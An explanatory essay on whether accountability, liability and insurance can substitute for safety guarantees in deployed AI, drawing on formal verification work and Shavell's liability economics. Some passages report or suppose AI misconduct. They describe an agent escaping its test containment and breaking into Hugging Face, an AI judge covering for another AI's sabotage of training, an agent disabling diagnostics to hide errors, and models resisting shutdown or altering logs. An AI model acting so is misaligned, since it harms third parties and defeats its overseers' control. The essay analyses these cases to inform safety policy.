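# Can accountability replace safety guarantees in deployed AI systems?

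## What accountability and safety guarantees are, and what replacement would mean

A safety guarantee is an assurance, given before a system is deployed, that specified harms will not occur or will stay below a stated rate. It may rest on a proof, a tested bound or a structured argument. Accountability means that an actor must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, and it mostly operates after the event. Few deployed AI systems come with a safety guarantee, but many come with logs, named owners, audits and legal liability. The question is whether these can replace the missing guarantee.

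At least two firms are usually involved. The developer builds an AI model or system, and the deployer puts it to use.

### Accountability and its neighbours

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything they approve of in an institution. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written about the European Union, compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower sense. In this sense, an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which range from a fine to a ruined reputation.

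Bovens uses "may" deliberately, because he thinks the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates accountability from merely supplying information. Transparency alone is therefore not enough. A company that publishes its incident logs is transparent, but it isn't accountable unless some specific person or body has the standing to question it about those logs and act on the answers.

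People often confuse accountability with traceability, attribution and liability. Traceability means that records make it possible to reconstruct what a system did and which people or firms shaped it. It usually depends on an audit trail, a protected, time-ordered record of events that others can check later. Attribution uses that reconstruction to identify the person or organisation that others then hold responsible. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or undergo punishment for it. One of these can easily exist without another. A firm can keep perfect logs that no court ever reads. An insurer can pay a claim without anyone having to explain anything, which is liability with hardly any accountability. Bovens points out that ombudsmen often have no formal power to punish but still secure redress.

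*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis on autonomous systems, contains one tool for safety and another for accountability. Cano Córdoba built "shields", software that enforces safety rules on an agent's actions, and tested them in driving simulators, where they were meant to keep a car from hitting other road users. The thesis also presents a method for use after an accident, which estimates from counterfactual versions of the event how far the agent's behaviour was intentional. This method helps attribute responsibility for a collision but does not prevent it.

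Accountability operates after the event, but Bovens describes two ways it can prevent harm. Many actors anticipate a bad verdict and adjust their conduct beforehand; the resulting reduction in harm is deterrence. Actors may also learn from having to account for a failure, and so may others in the same position, though this can prevent only later failures. An accountability arrangement can be well worth having even if it prevents no harm, because, as Bovens notes, a public inquiry after a disaster can give victims a platform and bring some closure.

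### Kinds of guarantee

Guarantees differ in how many situations they cover. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, write S(γ) for the set of adversarial scenarios about which a guarantee γ makes a claim, and order guarantees like this:

S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal)

An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that somebody tried, a distributional one covers a specified distribution of inputs, and a universal one covers every possible input. In practice, a developer can offer a formal proof, a statistical bound or a safety case, ordered roughly from strongest to weakest.

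A formal proof shows that a stated property holds in every case that a mathematical description of a system allows. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

A statistical bound comes from testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that failed at random, on average once per million miles, would still pass this test about 37% of the time, and anyone who wants 95% confidence has to loosen the bound to about three failures per million miles. The bound also stops applying when conditions change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.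 Deliberate attack is worse, because an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, and users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists expert elicitation, tabletop exercises and forecasting as possible evidence, alongside formal verification. A safety case that includes a proof may be very strong, while one that relies on a panel's opinion is about as reliable as the panel. Deployers may also have to base their safety cases partly on another organization's. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines whether a fictional robot maker, RobotCorp, could use Google DeepMind's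 safety justification about scheming (an AI's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) as one component of its own case. A deployer that doubts such a component can add protections at its own level.

Dalrymple and colleagues want something much stronger than any of this for high-risk AI. Their programme, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate would ideally be a proof, but it could also be a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computing power. Engineers already write specifications for narrow jobs, such as keeping a robot from colliding with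 things. Writing one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice is far harder, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The first is that a verifier can take the model's unreliability into account. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps deserves confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This acknowledges the model's errors, but the resulting guarantee can be weak. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the lower bound for a thousand-step proof is about 37%. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That seems a fair point about catastrophic loss of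 control, but it is much weaker for ordinary harms, because a system can bungle a routine task even if no human or machine has a good model of the surroundings. Their last reply, which applies to accountability too, is that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world and a world model merely makes them explicit.

The world model remains the hard part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes formally guaranteed world models in its research agenda and calls them challenging to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents verifiable learned models as a vision for the next generation of agents, though it cites work in which researchers learned world models whose error can be measured.

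Theorists have also found limits on safety verification. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) attributes one limit to the mismatch between what a formal system can describe and how much information an individual case contains. Extra computing power does not remove this limit. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states its theorem about gatekeeping AI agents. However, a verifier that cannot certify every safe program may still certify the one that a company wants to use.

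### What can be proved in late 2026

For a long time, the trouble with formal verification was the amount of work it took. seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, has a proof that its code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recall that this took experts years. AI has reduced the work required. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that language models suit the job because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model produces nonsense.

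Within a year, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a project with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and the work took a few weeks. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned them into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that a program started from any of 239 test entry points exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. This holds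 for a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, inside a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. The libraries may still have other bugs.

A proof announced a week later covers an entire Linux process running a program on x86, a much more widely used processor design. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The proof is about the machine code itself, so it does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

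This is remarkable progress, and Keles (2026) is optimistic about it in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus explain how these bugs arise. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a distributed database, and got essentially the model in the appendix of a paper on the general algorithm Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across frontier models, such specifications scored near 100% on syntax but around 46% on conformance to the real code. The theorem can also be stated incorrectly. Given 3ˣ = 5 and the false conclusion that 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it is 45), one AI tool silently declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false conclusion became provable.

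All these proofs concern code that a person or an AI wrote to do a describable job. The program that runs a language model is also fairly ordinary software, which multiplies large arrays of numbers. An engineer could prove that this program never crashes and does the arithmetic correctly without learning whether the model will give a customer bad advice. The model's behaviour comes from the numbers, which came from training and which nobody wrote. To prove something about that behaviour, an engineer would have to define the bad behaviour mathematically and would usually need a world model too, since harm depends on outcomes in the world as well as on the system's output. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes a similar point about software agents, arguing that a proof can settle questions within its formal model, but only observation can show whether that model fits the world.

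Moon and Varshney avoid the problem by assuming nothing about how the model behaves. They treat the AI as an oracle that might emit any action and prove that the software between it and the outside world lets through only actions that a policy permits. They did this for PocketFlow, a minimalist framework for building AI agents. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's capabilities or goals, but only if every effect on the outside world passes through the verified layer. It doesn't cover what the AI writes, such as whether it is truthful.

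Most working protection for agents is more modest. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that run-time monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them, was the only approach with demonstrated production use, and that its guarantees extend one or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agent to complete the task safely. This fits a lesson from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which Dobbe (2022) repeats in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. She holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, because safety is a property of the whole arrangement of machines, people and institutions, which can do damage even when every part works as designed.

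### The test: a chain of five links

For most of what deployed AI does, then, a full guarantee is not available at present, and it makes sense to ask what accountability could do instead. Accountability replaces a guarantee only if it lowers expected harm (the probability of each harm times its severity, added up) about as far as the guarantee would have. For that, a chain has to hold:

1. A record of the event exists.
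2. The record leads to some person or firm.
3. Consequences follow for that party.
4. The party expected this beforehand.
5. The party was able to act differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts of responsibility share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. Philosophers require these conditions so that blame is fair, but prevention also depends on them, because a threat cannot change the conduct of someone who did not foresee it or had no alternative.

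Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent, built on another company's model, to merge duplicate customer accounts, and the agent deletes several thousand records that were not duplicates. For anyone to be held accountable, someone has to notice the deletion, which may take months if the customers are inactive. The logs have to include the command, the instructions that led to it and the model version, and they have to be stored where the agent could not overwrite them.

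Say they do. They show that the agent issued the deletion, but an agent can't pay a fine. The next candidates are the engineer who gave it permission to delete, the manager who saw no need for an approval step, and the developer whose model misidentified duplicates. With so many contributors, it may be hard to hold any of them responsible, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Even if the retailer is found responsible, it may face no consequences, since few customers will sue over a lost order history and a regulator may never hear of it.

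For accountability to prevent harm, people must also expect consequences when they make the choice that matters, which here was the engineer's choice of permissions months earlier. If similar mishaps had always passed without consequences, the engineer had little reason to think about them, and a large fine afterwards comes too late to protect these records. People must also be able to act differently. The engineer could have limited the agent to ten deletions at a time, but a clerk who must approve several hundred of the agent's actions an hour can hardly do anything differently. Disciplining the clerk would make the next batch of records no safer, even though the retailer had a record of what happened, found someone to blame and punished them, and the clerk may well have dreaded all of it.

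Good performance at one link doesn't make up for failure at another. If each link held four times out of five, and independently, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. These numbers are only illustrative, and in practice the links surely affect one another, but they show why excellent logs by themselves establish rather little. Even if every link holds, it remains an open question how large a threat must be to make precautions worthwhile for the party concerned. That calculation is central to deterrence theory.

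### Replacing, supplementing, and harm that cannot be undone

Accountability has to do more to replace a guarantee than to supplement one. The retailer could put the agent behind a verified layer of the kind Moon and Varshney describe, with a policy that blocks every deletion without a prior backup. That would rule out unrecoverable deletion through the layer, whatever the model did. The agent could still merge two customers who share a name, because the policy permits merging. Logs and liability could then give someone a reason to keep bad merges rare, and to make sure the agent cannot bypass the layer, because the proof assumes it can't. With the layer in place, accountability only has to reduce harm somewhat further. If it replaced the layer, it would have to control all of these risks by itself, though it would have less to match where the only guarantee available is a weakly supported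 safety case.

How much this matters depends on whether the harm is compensable, meaning that payment or repair can make it good. Customers who lose loyalty points can get them back. Accountability helps them even if nobody expected to be held accountable, because it shifts the loss to the retailer, although it doesn't reduce the total loss. If the same agent deletes a hospital record that lists a drug allergy and a patient dies as a result, the harm is irreversible. A court can award money to the family, but accountability could have helped the patient only by changing somebody's conduct beforehand. Engineering can make some otherwise irreversible harms repairable. A nightly backup turns most deletions into a nuisance, though it would not have saved the patient unless someone had noticed the missing record before giving the drug.

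## How the threat of liability is supposed to prevent harm

The economic theory of liability assumes that a firm cares only about its own costs. The firm will take a precaution if it costs less than the damages the firm expects to avoid paying, so making it pay for harm should make it careful. The theory mostly concerns tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them or damage their property. Much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School.

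### The firm's calculation

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers a firm that spends an amount x on care. More spending lowers p(x), the probability of harm. Let L be the size of the harm, A the firm's assets, and q the probability that someone traces the harm to the firm and makes it pay. The firm chooses the x that minimises

x + q · p(x) · min(L, A)

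The formula uses the smaller of L and A because a firm can't lose more than it has. Society bears x + p(x) · L, so the firm's interests match society's only if q is 1 and the firm could pay L in full. In the five-link chain, q covers the record, the attribution and the consequences. The model assumes that the firm foresees all this and that some spending on care would work.

Suppose a company's AI agent could cause $1,000,000 of harm. With no spending on care the chance of this is 10%, with $10,000 it is 4%, and with $30,000 it is 1%. The firm's expected total costs, in dollars, are then:

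| Care | Chance of harm | q = 1, ample assets | q = 0.5, ample assets | q = 0.1, ample assets | q = 1, assets of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100,000 | 50,000 | **10,000** | **10,000** |
| 10,000 | 4% | 50,000 | **30,000** | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| 30,000 | 1% | **40,000** | 35,000 | 31,000 | 31,000 |

A firm that always gets caught and can always pay chooses the highest level of care. If it gets caught half the time, it chooses the middle level, and if it gets caught one time in ten, it spends nothing on care. A firm with only $100,000 also spends nothing, even though it always gets caught.

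The last two columns contain the same numbers, but the remedies differ. Better logs could raise the rich firm's q from 0.1 to 1 and move it from no care to the highest level. They would not change the poor firm's level of care, because its q is already 1.

Partial improvements in traceability can also have no effect. For a rich firm in this example, raising q from 1% to 15% changes nothing, while raising it from 15% to 20% makes the middle level of care worthwhile and cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 4%. The change is abrupt because the firm has only three options. But there is a similar range where improvements have no effect when care varies smoothly, since Shavell (1986) proves in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm with low enough assets takes no care at all.

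Shavell treats q as fixed, but a firm that runs an AI system usually decides what the system logs. In the example, a rich firm that could lower q from 1 to 0.1 by keeping poor records would cut its expected costs from $40,000 to $10,000. It would pay up to $30,000 for worse logs, which is a good reason not to let the firm decide what its audit trail contains.

The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that negligence can work better on firms with limited assets, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Under strict liability, a firm with $600,000 would choose the middle level of care, which would cost it $34,000, over the highest, which would cost $36,000. Under negligence, if the courts required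 the highest level, the firm would spend the $30,000 on care and owe nothing.

A negligence rule has two drawbacks that matter for AI. First, a court has to know both how much care was appropriate and how much the firm took, and it will overlook care that it cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror, and the equivalent for an AI developer might be how seriously its engineers took an odd test result. Second, a careful firm does not pay for the harm that remains, so it has too little reason to ask whether it should run the system at all. Under negligence, a rich firm would go ahead with a deployment that is worth $35,000 to it and costs it $30,000, even though the deployment costs society $40,000.

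Not deploying a system may be the most dependable precaution when nobody knows how to make it reliable. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, and recognises that this liability might make many current uses commercially unattractive. Under the economic theory, ending those uses is a success if they do more harm than good.

### Liability or rules in advance

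A government can also require precautions before anything goes wrong. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) gives four factors for choosing between liability and such regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves decisions about care to private parties, who often know the most about their own situation. A retailer, for example, knows which customer records its AI agent can delete, while a regulator writing rules for every retailer does not. But the retailer may know very little about the model inside the agent. In an extension of Shavell's formal model, the regulator knows something about the risk that firms don't, and firms that underestimate the danger take too little care even when they expect to pay for the harm. A public body that collected incident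 reports from thousands of deployers could be in this position, because it might spot a fault that each deployer had seen only once.

If an AI system could do far more damage than its owner could pay for, that is a reason to prefer regulation to liability. This applies to a start-up whose agent handles other people's money, and even to the largest developer if the harm is a catastrophe.

People often don't sue when harm is hard to trace, appears years later or is spread over many victims, and AI can cause all three kinds of harm. Schneier calculates that an error rate of about 10% over more than five trillion Google searches a year would mean 16,000 wrong AI summaries a second. That figure assumes every search produces a summary. Most of the errors are benign, but even a small harmful fraction would vastly exceed the number of lawsuits. People won't sue over a wrong opening time, though a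 Canadian fiddler whom a summary falsely identified as a sex offender did sue Google.

Liability is cheaper to run than regulation because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check everyone, including those who are careful. This advantage disappears when a system harms millions of people slightly, because proving each loss separately would cost more than inspecting the system once.

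These factors rarely all favor the same method, and Shavell concludes that combining regulation and liability is often best. In his numerical example, each firm could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the regulator can't tell the firms apart. Without liability, the regulator should require each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the regulator should lower the requirement to $70 and liability should be added. The threat of a lawsuit then makes firms that could cause more than about $13,000 of harm spend more than $70, so the requirement affects only the rest. If assets are $60,000 and the chance of suit is 50%, liability adds nothing and the requirement should go back up to $86.12.

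In this model, liability can replace advance requirements only when whoever causes harm is always sued and can always pay the damages. When those conditions fail moderately, liability still allows a more lenient requirement, but when they fail badly, it does not deter harm.

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that meeting a safety standard should reduce a firm's liability in some cases and remove it entirely in others, because courts make errors and the resulting unpredictability discourages firms from doing useful things. Courts could easily make many errors about a technology as new as AI. But removing liability entirely makes sense only if the standard covers most of what can go wrong, and it is hard to see how any current standard could do that for general-purpose AI agents.

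### Firms that cannot pay

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. In an example from Shavell's 1986 paper, a party with $30,000 in assets would lose no more from a $100,000 accident than from a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses only because most of those losses would fall on other people.

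Such firms also have little reason to buy insurance. If the party with $30,000 insured itself for the full $100,000, 70% of its premium would cover losses it would never have had to pay. A government can require insurance, but whether this improves safety depends on what the insurer can see.

In the earlier example, a firm has $200,000 and always gets caught. Without insurance, it chooses the middle level of care because its expected cost is $18,000, compared with $20,000 for no care. If it must buy full cover of $1,000,000, an insurer that can observe its care will charge $100,000 for no care, $40,000 for the middle level and $10,000 for the highest. The firm then does best to choose the highest level and pay the $10,000 premium. If the insurer can't observe care, the premium doesn't depend on it, so the firm gains nothing from being careful and takes no care. The insurer expects this and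 charges $100,000. Victims can now collect in full, but the chance of harm is 10%, up from 4% without insurance.

Shavell considers several other remedies. The law can also hold liable a richer party that has some control over the risk. In AI, this might mean making a large developer liable for what small deployers do with its model. The law can require firms to have minimum assets, though this also keeps out worthwhile firms. It can also threaten managers with prison, or tax the expected harm. A firm with $100,000 can't pay for $1 million of damage, but if the damage has a 1% chance of happening, the firm can pay a $10,000 tax on the risk. To set the tax, the state must estimate the probability beforehand, which may be very hard for a new AI system.

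### Harm too large to compensate

Some possible harms exceed the assets of every firm and insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes literally existential risks as obviously uninsurable on the commercial market. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made the best-known proposal for using liability to address such harms. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. His essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the system kills one million people or two million.

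Weil proposes collecting the money before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, and the same weakness could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Suppose a weakness has a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion of uncompensable harm, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 10% chance of causing a modest accident. Punitive damages of $1 billion for the accident would also have an expected cost of $100 million. If fixing the weakness reduces both risks in proportion, the developer has as much reason to fix it as a developer that could pay for the catastrophe.

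Weil also wants compulsory insurance, because the developer has to be able to pay the $1 billion. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a February talk, his framework combines punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. In his own summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that existing US law is inadequate because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages.

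*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises several objections. Punishing a company for a catastrophe that didn't happen would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small harms that correlate with catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Even if courts find some, juries would have to estimate the correlation, so developers would receive a noisy signal about what they should fix.

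Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He replies that the damages formula should give heavy weight to how strongly the particular small harm is correlated with the uninsurable risk. That is the right aim, but it makes the formula depend on the quantity that juries would find hardest to estimate. The proposal also does nothing to prevent a catastrophe that isn't preceded by a smaller accident.

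*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on risk. This avoids waiting for a suitable accident, but someone still has to price the risk. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) follows the precedent of nuclear power and proposes that developers alone be strictly liable for critical AI incidents, up to a cap. The cap weakens deterrence less than one might expect, because a firm can't pay more than it has anyway. Making only developers liable keeps premiums down and reduces litigation, but it also removes the threat of liability from deployers, who decide what an agent can access.

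Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) responds that liability directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI and should be the main instrument of AI governance. By Shavell's factors, the case for regulation is clearest for harms that nobody can pay for. Weil's scheme could overcome this objection if small accidents reliably revealed the risk of large ones, but there is little reason to be confident that they do.

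### What insurers sell in 2026

Compulsory insurance would require insurers that are willing to cover AI and able to tell careful firms from careless ones. Many established insurers are moving away from covering it. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US policies, produced forms that from January 2026 let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the definition includes any system trained on data that can create text, images, code or other content, which covers practically every chatbot. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that by July, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes was seeing more and more insurers apply to state regulators to use three such exclusions. The insurer Berkley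 goes further in some products for directors and professionals by excluding any claim that involves the use, development or deployment of AI, as Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe.

Many customers seem not to have noticed the AI exclusions in their policies. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that most clients of insurance brokers haven't checked their policies. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so Kenneally benefits from this view, but the spread of the exclusions supports it. Other policies don't mention AI, and a report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026)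 warns that this could lead to disputed claims.

In theory, losing insurance could make a firm more careful, because its own assets are at risk again. This happens only if the firm knows it has lost coverage. A firm that wrongly believes it is insured takes as little care as an insured one, and its victims can collect only from its assets.

Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap. In November, Cowbell announced a separate policy for smaller US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, Insurance Journal reports in *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Armilla offers up to $25 million per organisation, according to the website AI Productivity, which is substantial for a faulty customer-service agent but would provide only $25 per death in Weil's example of a million deaths.

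Whether these policies make AI safer depends on what the insurers can observe. Francis-Pike and colleagues say some insurers are considering pricing cover on a company's AI controls, which would reward care if those controls reduce harm. The checklists insurers already use for hacking risks may help little, since standard cybersecurity controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents, according to Hinton's article. The start-up Harbor has a more promising approach. It plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that does this can observe much of the client's care and provides some of it. But Harbor has raised only $10 million, and it could become judgment-proof itself unless larger insurers back its policies.

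### Threatening the firm when the model acts

Liability and insurance influence firms, but AI models increasingly choose the actions. DeBardeleben (2026) calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry" in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. A person who misuses authority may lose a job or a professional reputation, and knows this when deciding what to do. Engineers can retrain an AI agent or shut it down after it does damage, but that prospect doesn't deter the agent because it has no career to protect.

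DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen a numerical tolerance or switch off a diagnostic, which would let the simulation finish but hide a physical error. A scientist tempted to do this would worry about getting caught. The agent may be able to predict that the change will hide the error, but that doesn't mean it would suffer any consequences it predicts.

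An obvious reply is that none of this matters if the firm fears liability enough. Courts and regulators hold the companies that build and operate an autopilot accountable, not the autopilot itself, and those companies then have a reason to make it safe. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right and does not want to shift blame from deployers to models. Shavell's 2005 survey also supports the reply. Employees can often cause far more harm than they could pay for, so the law makes employers liable, and employers respond by training their staff, buying safer equipment or turning down dangerous work. An AI model is in effect an employee with no assets, so the same reasoning applies to the companies that deploy it.

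An employee who might lose their job adds some caution of their own, including in situations the employer never thought about. When an agent replaces the employee, this caution disappears unless the developer has trained something similar into the model or the deployer has built a control that has the same effect. The firm's liability hasn't changed, but the firm may need to spend more on care to keep the probability of harm where it was. DeBardeleben therefore insists that the firm must turn its accountability into controls on the agent before the agent acts.

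Still, prevention depends on how often the agent switches off the diagnostic, whatever the reason. If training makes it do so less often than a nervous scientist would, the asymmetry does not weaken prevention. DeBardeleben accepts that the pressure on humans is often weak and that AI systems will outperform many people at many tasks. Deterring the firm can therefore be enough if it has enough at stake and knows which controls work.

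A company may not know about the flaw that leads to harm. In July 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI security test escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. According to DeBardeleben, no person directed each step, but OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. Liability can influence all of these choices. However, the agent escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, and even the threat of a lawsuit cannot make a company fix a flaw it hasn't found. The company can only add further barriers in case one fails.

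DeBardeleben recommends separating the process that proposes an action from those that approve and audit it. In the simulation example, one component would propose the change, another would examine it alongside the diagnostic evidence, and sensitive changes would need further approval. The reviewer must differ enough from the first component to notice what that component missed. In simulated experiments by Anthropic that DeBardeleben cites, an AI judge declined to report another AI's sabotage of a training run because the judge shared the saboteur's objection to the training.

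Developers could instead try to give models something to lose, such as their own continued operation. Most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their future, so they currently have little to lose. DeBardeleben also warns that a model with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. Under the deterrence formula, anyone who faces a penalty can reduce the expected penalty by taking care, which lowers p, or by avoiding detection, which lowers q. Avoiding detection may be much easier for an agent that can alter its own logs.

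## Why responsibility spread over many people and firms weakens prevention

Shavell's basic model contains one firm, which decides how careful to be and pays if it gets caught. Deployed AI rarely involves only one firm. For example, one company trains a model, another builds an agent on it, and a third gives the agent access to its customers' records. When something goes wrong, it may be hard to work out whom to hold responsible. Even if everyone knows who contributed, each contributor may have had too little reason to take care.

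### The problem of many hands

The phrase "problem of many hands" goes back to a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson about public officials. So many of them contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson explains in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that blaming individuals punishes some people who could not have prevented the outcome, while blaming only the organisation makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. Both responses are unfair and weaken incentives, because people have less reason to change conduct they don't expect to answer for.

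Thompson argues that officials can be responsible for an outcome even if someone else would have done the same thing in their place. Officials often offer this as an excuse, and in a large organisation it is often true. But if it excuses one official, it excuses each of the others in turn, and nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. Executives are also responsible for a blunder they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because the company rewarded its staff for finishing fast.

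Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996 and listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. She and her co-authors reconsidered the four barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

The first barrier to accountability is that many people contribute to a system (the "many hands" problem), and machine learning adds more of them. Some people define the task, and others choose the data, select a model, tune it and monitor it in use. They often start from a general-purpose model that many people had already helped build at another company. If a bank adapts such a model and it treats some loan applicants unfairly, the fault may lie with the developer for not stating what the model was unsuitable for, or with the bank for not checking. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing this sort of harm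 as a solvable technical problem.

The second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. This excuse has become more plausible because some error really is inevitable in machine learning. Engineers usually suspect that a model scoring 100% has fitted its training data too closely.

The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, engineers show that a tumour detector is 94% accurate, and it achieves that accuracy in use. Six patients in a hundred still get a wrong answer, and the engineers can tell each of them that the system is performing as promised. The error rate then looks like a fact about the machine, even though people decided that 94% was good enough. A statistical guarantee can therefore weaken accountability for the harms it permits.

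Nissenbaum called the last barrier ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what those products do. Some also cite trade secrets when they refuse to let independent auditors examine their systems. These companies are easy to identify, so better records alone would do little to remove this barrier.

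These barriers can weaken. Many researchers developed training methods to correct the bias behind unfair predictions, though they could have dismissed such predictions as an unavoidable result of biased data. Cooper and colleagues hope the field will treat other harms the same way.

### Two problems, and three firms

Later writers extended the problem of many hands to include future action. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, an essay on how technology separates people from the effects of their acts, reports that the philosophers van de Poel and Zwart distinguish two varieties of the problem. In the backward-looking variety, something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible. In the forward-looking variety, people need to act together to achieve something, and preventing harm often requires this.

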